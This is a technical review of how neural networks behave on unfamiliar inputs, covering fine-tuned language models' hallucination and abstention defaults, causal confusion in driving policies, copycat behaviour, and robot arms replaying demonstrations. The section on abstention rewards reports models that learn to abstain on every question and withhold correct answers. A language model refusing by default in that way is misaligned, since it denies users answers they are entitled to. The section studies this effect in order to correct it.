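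Classifiers can abstain too. With these rewards, naming a class has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent, and an engineer could add that threshold to a classifier. Kang and colleagues built such a system as an upper bound, using the unfamiliar test data to correct its confidence. The reward predictor performed fairly close to that bound without that data.

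The reward predictor is cautious because of the actions in its training data. The constant it reverts to for each action is that action's average reward in the data, which is −3.5 for naming a class because most of those choices were wrong. Other datasets, such as recordings of skilled drivers, contain mostly good choices. If 95 percent of the choices to name a class had been right, the average would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75. That is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverted to these averages would name a class. Predicting rewards makes caution the default only if the data contain enough bold actions that went wrong.

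### Defaults in fine-tuned language models

Developers pretrain language models on a broad range of text, then fine-tune them on a smaller set of examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models also have a default output on unfamiliar inputs, but that it comes only from the fine-tuning examples about things the model did not learn in pretraining.

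When a fine-tuning question concerns familiar facts, the model can build on what it already associates with them. For an unfamiliar question it has little to build on, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with such questions. The best it can do without using the question is what they call an intelligent "blind guess",

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ),

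where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, and sᵢ is the target response or the reward function for example i. The formula matches that of the optimal constant solution apart from this restriction. Their hypothesis is that the model gives the same blind guess when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times, changing only how they labeled or rewarded the examples. The worse the pretrained model did on a question, the more unfamiliar they rated it. One test used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They trained the first model on data whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second model, they kept that even spread only for the familiar examples, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test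 questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second model's approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C.

Three models were trained on TriviaQA, a set of questions with short written answers, using different labels. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar examples gave that response more often instead. The third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity. Its responses were also unrelated to familiarity, which shows that the effect depended on which questions had the label.

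In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine what a model does by default on unfamiliar questions. One version of a model earned +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining. The other version had the same rewards, except that abstaining earned 0. A guess that is right with probability p earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, or −1.75 for a random choice among four options. Random guessing therefore earned more than abstaining in the first version and less in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the first version increasingly guessed, and the second increasingly abstained.

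Reward models, which score other models' responses during training, also had defaults. If all the unfamiliar examples in their training data had high scores, they gave high scores to unfamiliar responses, including false ones. The researchers avoided this by training a reward model on responses from the same pretrained model, which was usually wrong about unfamiliar topics, so most unfamiliar examples had low scores. Using this reward model instead of a standard one raised the share of true facts from 53 to 64 percent in generated biographies and from 54 to 80 percent in plot summaries.

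Kang, Wallace and colleagues note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also note that they fine-tuned each model for a specific task. If the result carries over to driving policies built on pretrained models, the default action would depend on what the drivers did in scenes that pretraining had not covered well. That action could be braking, even if braking is rare in the data as a whole.

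Studies of models' internal workings also find that fine-tuning can link a response, such as refusal, to unfamiliar inputs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. identified directions in a model's internal activity that represent whether it recognizes a person or thing. By changing the activity along these directions, they could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar things or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found the directions in the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training reused an existing signal. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and that features for known entities suppress the refusal.

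### When rewards for abstaining go too far

The reward values determine how sure a model should be before it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 80 percent for λ = 4, the same as in the image task, and 50 percent for λ = 1, the setting in *TruthRL* (2025). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adjusting the reward for abstaining trades accuracy against false answers.

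Training does not always produce the policy that these thresholds describe. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often came to abstain on every question. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups that included an abstention had wrong answers but no correct one, so abstaining scored highest. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned which questions it could answer. Once every response in a group was an abstention, all the scores were equal and the model could learn nothing more from that group.

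The paper's own method rewards abstaining only when none of the sampled answers is correct. It also has a first stage that trains on part of the data with a plain reward for correct answers. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
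| +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

With the plain reward, the model gave the most correct answers and never abstained. With the three fixed rewards, it made far fewer errors but answered fewer questions correctly than it had before training. A model that abstains by default can therefore withhold answers that it would have got right.

### Networks that do not revert

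Kang, Setlur and colleagues report two exceptions to their finding. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant, and its internal features grew instead of shrinking. The other exception was a network that estimated age from photos of faces. Its predictions reverted to the constant when they blurred the photos, but when they added speckled noise, it predicted higher ages. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strongly activate a feature the network has learned, and a strange object on the road might make a self-driving car brake for the same reason.

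Other work describes networks whose outputs keep growing. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² on values of x between −3 and 3. A network with the common ReLU activation computes a function made of straight pieces, and outside the data it extends the last piece. Beyond x = 3 it therefore predicts roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Neither network reverted to the optimal constant solution, which here is 3, the average of x² over the training range.

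Rocha and colleagues argue that both patterns occur, but under different conditions. Networks tend to converge on a constant when their inputs have many dimensions, when normalization layers keep internal signals within bounds, or when the output is a set of probabilities. Networks without normalization that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs tend to diverge. Rocha and colleagues consider convergence more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

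Of these conditions, high-dimensional input has the best support as an explanation for reversion. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests that with very many input dimensions, a network's response can be nearly constant over much of the unfamiliar region. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that without normalization, some training sets make the outputs of very wide networks grow without limit, and that a single normalization layer prevents this. When they trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, normalization raised the share of variation that the networks explained from 31 to about 50 percent. But a bounded output can still be far from the constant, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues saw features shrink in networks with and without normalization.

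Probabilities can't exceed 1, but they don't necessarily stay near the constant either. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and others that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. As one class's score outgrows the rest, its probability approaches 1. A camera image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because its pixel values have a fixed range. A driving policy's camera input is therefore more like Kang and colleagues' images than like the x² example, though the policy may also take in a few plain numbers, such as the car's speed.

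Even for simple functions, the training data alone do not determine what a network outputs outside their range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to compute sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π, where its relative error was 155.9 percent. The same kind of network, given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3 percent, although both fitted the training range equally well. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives conditions under which networks can extrapolate accurately, provided the function they are learning is regular enough. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) finds unpredictable behavior on inputs that could not occur in training, and much more predictable behavior after adding a little noise to the training inputs. The common tendency to revert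 to a constant output therefore depends on the architecture and on how the input is represented.

### Weather records and the problem of selection

Weather forecasting shows how easily researchers can mistake another effect for a tendency toward typical outputs. AI forecasting models are trained on decades of past weather, so a record-breaking heat wave is partly outside their training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a test in which AI models mostly beat a leading physics-based forecast overall but did worse on record-breaking events. Another study found that AI models underestimated records, and by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. It concluded that the models were structurally limited in extrapolating.

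*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. Those models output a single forecast, and a model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on some days, given all the available information, the temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C. The forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 38 °C. Someone who later looks only at the days that reached 40 °C will find that every forecast was 2 degrees too low, although nothing was wrong with the forecasts.

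They therefore tested AI models that forecast a range of outcomes, and they scored every case, including those where no record was broken. For heat and cold records, these models beat the physics-based system at almost every lead time and margin. For wind, the advantage faded for larger records and longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds that such models miss far fewer heat records, but it does not rule out limits on extrapolation. A driving test that includes only scenes where the human driver braked hard has the same selection problem, at least for a policy that outputs an average.

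### Policies that act over many steps

The constant also differs from the typical action in a given scene. If a mattress lies in a bend, a policy that reverts to the constant would steer straight and leave the road, because the average steering angle over all recordings is close to zero. A policy making a default error, in the sense used here, would follow the bend and hit the mattress. A single odd object in an otherwise familiar scene may not change the network's features enough to cause much reversion. When a policy's plan stays the same after someone inserts an obstacle, the policy may have responded to the familiar part of the scene.

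Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested single decisions and left imitation learning, Q-learning and multistep problems to future work. No one seems to have directly tested an imitation-trained policy for reversion yet. Such a test would need to present steadily less familiar scenes and measure whether the policy's actions approach the average over all recordings or stay close to what suits the nearest familiar scene.

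Q-learning networks, which estimate the future reward of each action, can fail in a different way, by overestimating the reward of unfamiliar actions. This pushes a policy toward those actions and away from typical behavior. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) attributes diverging estimates to networks becoming linear far from the data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) limits overestimation with layer normalization. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds that normalization reduces overestimation but leaves estimates too high for actions outside the feasible range.

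On unfamiliar inputs, robot policies often repeat a whole movement from training rather than output an average action. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), after researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, a robot policy kept grasping at the place where the bottle usually stood. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that changed instructions led policies to carry out other tasks from their demonstrations. Averaging all the demonstrated movements would not produce either behavior.

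## Causal confusion and the copying of past actions

A policy can fit its training data almost perfectly and still respond to the wrong part of its input, as the *PlanT 2.0* planner did with the traffic cones. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied failures in which a cloned policy misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. Such a policy can do well in open-loop tests, where the misleading input still predicts the expert's actions, but it can fail when its own actions determine what that input shows.

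"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates this with a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a network can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that network drives the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it never starts braking. A second policy learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. It has to use pedestrians ahead to predict braking, and it drives well even though it has less information.

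### When more information makes a policy worse

To test this idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but did not receive the previous action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted on their own, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison policies, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert better but scored lower in the game.

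The researchers had added these misleading inputs themselves. As evidence that the problem also arises naturally, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two driving policies that were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted held-out driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other policy. These counts varied widely.

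The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. Suppose the input consists of n separate factors, such as the brake light, the pedestrian and the car's speed. Each factor either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. In the first stage, one network learns a policy for every graph. Training repeatedly draws a random graph G, written as a list of n zeros and ones, and sets the excluded factors to zero:

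π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X is the input and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network also receives G itself, so it can tell an excluded factor from one that happens to be zero.

In the second stage, the researchers search for the right graph by intervening. They either run the policy under different graphs and record its total reward, or ask an expert to label the states where the graphs lead to the most different actions. Testing all 2ⁿ graphs would take too long, so they fit a linear model that gives each factor its own weight. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, they identified the true causes within tens of episodes by running the policy.

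The method needs inputs that are already separated into meaningful factors. When the researchers mixed the factors in the hill-climbing task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to separate the images into factors, and expert labels did not help in those games. Trial runs also require letting wrong policies act, which could mean putting a car that ignores pedestrians on a real road.

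### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues describe a case of causal confusion in CARLA that had not been deliberately introduced. They call it the inertia problem. Their policy received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed, which it needed for choosing whether to accelerate or brake. But in the recordings, a stationary car, for instance one at a red light, almost always stays still in the next moment. A network can therefore learn that zero speed means no throttle, and a car that has stopped may not start again when the light turns green.

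Codevilla and colleagues counted the runs that failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. In most test conditions, the best policies had learned from only 10 hours of data. Their explanation is that additional hours mostly repeat common situations, so the data's variety grows more slowly than its size.

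To reduce the problem, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encourages it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights instead of the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

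The training data alone do not determine how strongly a policy tends to stop. Of two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, one collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger and ran out of time more often.

A car that waits at a green light makes a default error by doing what would be right at a red light. This error is usually less dangerous than failing to brake, but a similar shortcut can cause a moving car to keep going when it should brake.

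### Policies that repeat their last action

Driving policies often receive several recent camera frames, because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. These frames can also reveal what the driver just did. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that policies learn to copy the previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the last action from its input. They call this the copycat problem.

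Suppose a recording of a driver has 100 steps, ten per second. The driver is already holding speed when it begins and continues to do so for 40 steps, brakes for 20 while a pedestrian crosses, and then holds speed again for 40. The action differs from the previous one only at steps 41 and 61, so a policy that always copies the previous action is right 98 percent of the time in an open-loop test. It misses both changes but seems to be only one step late, because at step 42 it copies the driver's recorded braking from step 41.

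In closed-loop driving, the only past actions the policy can copy are its own. It held speed at step 40, so it holds speed at step 41 and at every later step, and the car hits the pedestrian. A policy that responds to the road but makes a random mistake in 5 percent of steps scores only 95 percent on the recording. Yet it has a 95 percent chance of braking at step 41, and if it doesn't, it probably brakes a tenth of a second later. Recording at 20 steps per second would raise the copying policy's score to 99 percent without improving its driving.

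Emergencies mostly involve such changes, since avoiding an accident usually means acting differently from a moment ago. But many changes are routine, such as setting off at a green light. The copied action also isn't always the typical one, because a policy that copies its past actions will keep braking once it has begun to brake for no reason, even where driving on would be typical.

To test whether real policies behave like this, Wen and colleagues cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, using the joint positions from the two most recent time steps as input. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and in the hopping task the prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. A simulated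 walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

Predictable actions alone do not prove copying, because a robot that has fallen for another reason may also act predictably. In five of the six tasks, policies that received the earlier moment still did better than policies that received only the current positions.

Wen and colleagues train a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make this difficult. The next action is usually similar to the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that can't be inferred from the next one.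 A further penalty limits how much information the features carry overall.

In the hopping task, the policy trained with the adversary alone, without that penalty, had about ten times the error of plain cloning in predicting the expert's actions. But it received more than twice the reward, 683 compared with 293, so choosing between the two policies by prediction error would have meant picking the worse one.

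### Causal confusion or covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) attribute these failures to covariate shift, where the policy meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training, and reject the causal diagnosis. In the standard account, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats, the shift comes from the policy's compounding errors. Spencer and colleagues add that feedback makes this worse. If a car brakes by mistake, its previous action is now "brake", which makes it likely to brake again.

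A well-known bound describes how far such errors can compound. Let T be the number of steps and ε the rate at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in the expert's own states. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the expert. The policy has T opportunities to make its first error, each with an average probability of at most ε. After that error, it may be in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. If every error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1.

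This worst-case bound can be too loose to be informative. For the copier, T is 100 and ε is 0.02, so the bound allows an extra cost of 200, although the total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert's behavior exactly, and enough data brings ε down to zero. In the hard regime, the policy can't do this and reaches some states that never occur in the demonstrations, so it needs further help from the expert. In the intermediate regime, the policy is still imperfect, but it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did. The extra cost is then at most TCuε, where u is an upper bound on the cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. For this regime, they propose running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to demonstrations from states that the policy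 visits often.

Spencer and colleagues argue against the causal diagnosis because the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe all the relevant variables. Given unlimited data with every combination of inputs, cloning would learn what the expert responds to. For example, recordings in which the brake light was on while the driver was not braking would show that the light doesn't matter. On this view, the policy fails because it has too little data or because the network can't represent the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues accept that a cause visible only to the expert, such as the pedestrian hidden behind a van in the earlier example, would be a true confounder and would do harm even with unlimited data.

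As evidence, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations per task. In most tasks, the cloned policy came close to the expert. In the hopping task, for example, the clone earned a reward of 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from poor training. But Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors, so the results don't confirm their diagnosis either.

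The two accounts overlap considerably. De Haan and colleagues also hold that a shift in the inputs makes a misleading cue harmful, and Spencer and colleagues also say that policies come to rely on strongly predictive features. But compounding cannot be the whole explanation. When the copier first needs to brake, at step 41, the car is still exactly where the human driver was, so no shift has occurred. The copier's error there is one of the two it makes on the recording. Covariate shift explains why it does not recover at step 42.

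Several experiments could help to separate the accounts:

- Researchers could change only the suspected cue in a recorded scene, such as the brake light. If the action changes with it, the policy relies on the cue, and random errors that compound are not the whole story. But Spencer and colleagues' account predicts this reliance as well.
- They could keep the misleading input and add demonstrations that break its link with the expert's actions. If the failure disappears with enough such data and a large enough network, Spencer and colleagues are right about its cause. If it persists, a hidden cause is more likely.
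- They could reweight the existing demonstrations toward the states that the policy visits. If that restores good driving with the brake light still visible, correcting the shift is enough.

Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia failures rose with more data, but this isn't the right test of Spencer and colleagues' argument, because the additional hours were largely more of the same driving rather than recordings of stopped cars setting off under many different conditions.

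The remedy also depends on the diagnosis. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) address covariate shift by training a policy whose behavior converges back toward the demonstrations. This could help a car that has drifted off its line, but it is less clear how it would help one that is on the right line and waits for its own brake light to come on before braking.

### Corrections that depend on the action they correct

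Guo, Dong and colleagues described a further case in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026). They leave a large pretrained robot policy unchanged and train a small network, the residual head, to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over. The head learns to predict the difference between the operator's action a_h and the base policy's action a_b, and the robot then carries out the sum of a_b and the head's correction Δ.

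It seems natural to give the head the base action as an input, since that is what it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this turns the task into ordinary behavior cloning. The head's error is

Δ(a_b, x) − (a_h − a_b) = [a_b + Δ(a_b, x)] − a_h,

where x stands for the images and the robot's state. The bracket on the right is the complete action, so the head has the same error as a policy that predicts the operator's action directly. Every possible head corresponds to exactly one such policy, and the best head corresponds to the best policy. The head can cancel the base action by copying it with a minus sign, but it then has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers.

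Their solution is to withhold the base action and provide only the size of the movement it commands. They tested this in a simulated task where a robot places a soft pad on a target. Coverage is the overlap between the pad and the target as a share of their combined area.

| Policy | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a head that receives the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
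| With a head that does not | 95.0% | 80.4% |

The robot succeeded less often with the head that received the base action than with no correction. In many failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out.

The theorem doesn't show that a head given the base action must fail, because cloning can work well with enough data. It also covers every possible function of the inputs, so if the base policy always gives the same action for the same images and state, a sufficiently powerful head could work out that action, and the same algebra would apply even if the action were withheld. Withholding the action probably helps because a small head can't easily reconstruct it. This explanation fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and limited networks, although Guo and colleagues describe the failure as causal confusion.

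On a real robot, the method raised the success rate at inserting plugs into sockets from 10.0 percent (3 of 30 attempts) to 53.3 percent (16 of 30) after two hours of human takeovers. Retraining the whole policy on the same amount of human work reached 20.0 percent (6 of 30). In simulation, success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points across three kinds of base model. The researchers had selected the simulated tasks because one of those models did badly at them.

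One of the three was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They could not retrain it, so they described each takeover in its next prompt, and its success rate at putting a mug into a microwave rose from 94.8 to 99.6 percent. The prompt included the model's own previous target, so this gain does not test the theorem. The plug experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the base action either, because it included no comparison with a head that received that action.

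### Indicating which features matter

Demonstrators can also show what they are responding to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where players looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari games, and during training encouraged the network to respond most strongly to the same parts of the screen. The trained policy doesn't need gaze data.

When the screen also displayed the previous action, the method improved scores over plain cloning by an average of 27.1 percent across 15 games. Without the display, the gain was 13.0 percent. The method reversed only part of the drop in scores caused by the misleading display. In 11 of the 15 games, its score with the display was still below that of plain cloning without the display.

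In CARLA, driving scores rose by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and 8.5 percent on new routes, but the test used only one trained model per method. The paper's headline figures of 179 and 76 percent are larger because they compare the method's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods.

Teachers can also mark relevant objects directly. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), they attach physical markers to the objects and describe in words what matters. One network first trains on images with everything else blacked out, and a second then learns to extract the same features from complete images. In simulation, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left and right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while alternative methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

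Some of that advantage may come from additional data. Dai and colleagues also trained the feature network on images of the block in random positions, without demonstrated actions, so it could learn what the block looks like in the middle of the table. However, in a study where ten users had five minutes to teach with each method, robots also performed better after learning from marked demonstrations than from ordinary ones.

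In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for misleading features without asking the expert. They randomize the starting state of each demonstration, such as the angle of a pole balanced on a cart. They keep an image feature only if it is statistically related to some part of that state that is also related to the expert's next actions. A colored square that displays the previous action has no such relation at the start, so the method masks it. In the pole-balancing task, this worked nearly as well as covering the square by hand. A gap remained in a task with a two-jointed arm, probably because the network had not separated the image features cleanly.

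### Whether the remedies transfer

According to Guo and colleagues, each known case has needed either its own remedy or a general but demanding one, which is to repeatedly ask an expert what to do in the states the policy reaches. They say no specific remedy has been shown to work on another case. Wen and colleagues test this most directly by applying de Haan and colleagues' method to four of their own copycat tasks. The figures are average rewards, and higher is better.

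| Task | Plain cloning | de Haan and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Cheetah | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Reaching arm | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |

De Haan and colleagues' method did worse than plain cloning in all four of Wen and colleagues' tasks, although it had worked when the previous action was a separate input. Wen and colleagues believe it could not separate the relevant factors in these tasks. Randomly dropping the suspect input during training helped in de Haan and colleagues' hill-climbing and hopping tasks, but it also did poorly in the four tasks, where information about the previous action was spread over many inputs.

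Wen and colleagues' remedy produced no significant improvement when the input was images, which is mostly what a driving policy receives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their gaze method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A person's gaze can show that the brake light is irrelevant, but the policy may still be able to infer its previous action from the same road and cars that the person needs to watch.

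Most of these remedies also require someone to know in advance what is misleading or what is relevant. Codevilla and colleagues knew to target the speed reading, Wen and colleagues the previous action, and Guo and colleagues the base action. The methods of de Haan and colleagues and of Pfrommer and colleagues can search for the misleading factor, but only once the input has been separated into distinct factors. A driving policy may rely on a cue that nobody suspects until a rare scene in which the cue no longer predicts the right action.

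## Robot arms that repeat training movements in changed scenes

Researchers can check whether a robot arm is repeating a training movement by comparing the gripper's path with every path in the demonstrations. Repetition can be harder to identify when a car fails to brake. An arm can also miss an object in many different ways, so when it returns to the place where the object used to stand, that particular error suggests repetition.

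### A cup-grasping policy that replays its demonstrations

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied an arm that had learned to grasp a cup. It used a diffusion policy, which plans a whole sequence of actions at once. The policy starts from random numbers and turns them into actions by removing noise step by step:

xᵏ⁻¹ = α(xᵏ − γ ε(xᵏ, k) + z),

where xᵏ is the sequence with k steps to go, ε is a network's estimate of the noise in it, z is a little fresh noise, and α and γ are constants set in advance for each step. The network also receives the current camera images, so the result depends on the scene. Different random starts can lead to different sequences, which is why such a policy doesn't have to average two good options.

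Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. He and colleagues suspected that they simply store the demonstrated movements and replay them. To test this, they recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup in 30 evenly spaced positions, leaving out a square in the middle of the workspace. They then changed the scene in four ways:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
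- They moved it slowly from one training position to another, across the square they had left out.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup in a training position and added distractions, such as a hammer, unusual shadows, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's image.

For each trial they calculated a similarity score,

S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2),

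where d(r, 1) is the average distance between the robot's path and the closest demonstration, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that demonstration and the second-closest. A perfect copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the robot stays within 1 cm of one demonstration on average and the next is 10 cm away, the score is 0.9.

Under all four kinds of change, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training movements. When the cup was between four training positions, it replayed the movement for one of them instead of blending the four. When there were distractions, it tended to default to the same one or two movements, even when the image showed a cat or a dog. This differs from the reversion to a constant output described earlier, because the average of all 30 movements would have led toward the empty square in the middle.

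The fallback movements were familiar from training but no more typical than the others, because each movement occurred only once in the data. The score measures copying, not whether the robot gets the cup, and a copied movement can be correct. In the seven distraction tests, the cup was still in a training position, and the policy chose the right demonstration in five of them.

He and colleagues also built a policy that can only replay recorded movements. It finds the stored observation most similar to the current one and runs the movement recorded with it, or flags the scene as unfamiliar. It succeeded every time on the 30 training positions, as the diffusion policy had, and chose its actions about 300 times faster. So replay is enough for this task, although that alone doesn't prove that the diffusion policy also works by replay.

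The study tested one task with very little data. In a separate toy experiment, a large diffusion network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced only those points, while the same network trained on 100,000 points reproduced the whole outline. He and colleagues think diffusion policies may likewise begin to generalize with much larger datasets, but in 2025 they considered this beyond the state of the art.

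### Tests with moved, missing and replaced objects

Vision-language-action models learn from more data. These robot policies are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm must follow instructions such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its four task suites are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

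*LIBERO-PRO* objects that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore score above 90 percent by repeating its demonstrations. The arm described earlier, which kept grasping at the missing salad dressing, also picked up a can of alphabet soup when the researchers put one in the bottle's place. It made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with random letters. When they changed the positions of the objects in the Goal suite, the success rates of the models OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38 percent of the time.

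Part of this evidence is flawed. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that the benchmark's released code gave policies the original instruction in tests that were supposed to reword it or ask for a different task. An arm could therefore fail a test even though it followed the instruction it received. If the test with random letters ran on the same code, the policy never received them. The tests with moved objects are unaffected because their instructions stay the same.

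*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
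| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

These drops alone don't show that the arms are repeating training movements, because an arm that misses when the camera has moved may be making a movement that isn't in any demonstration.

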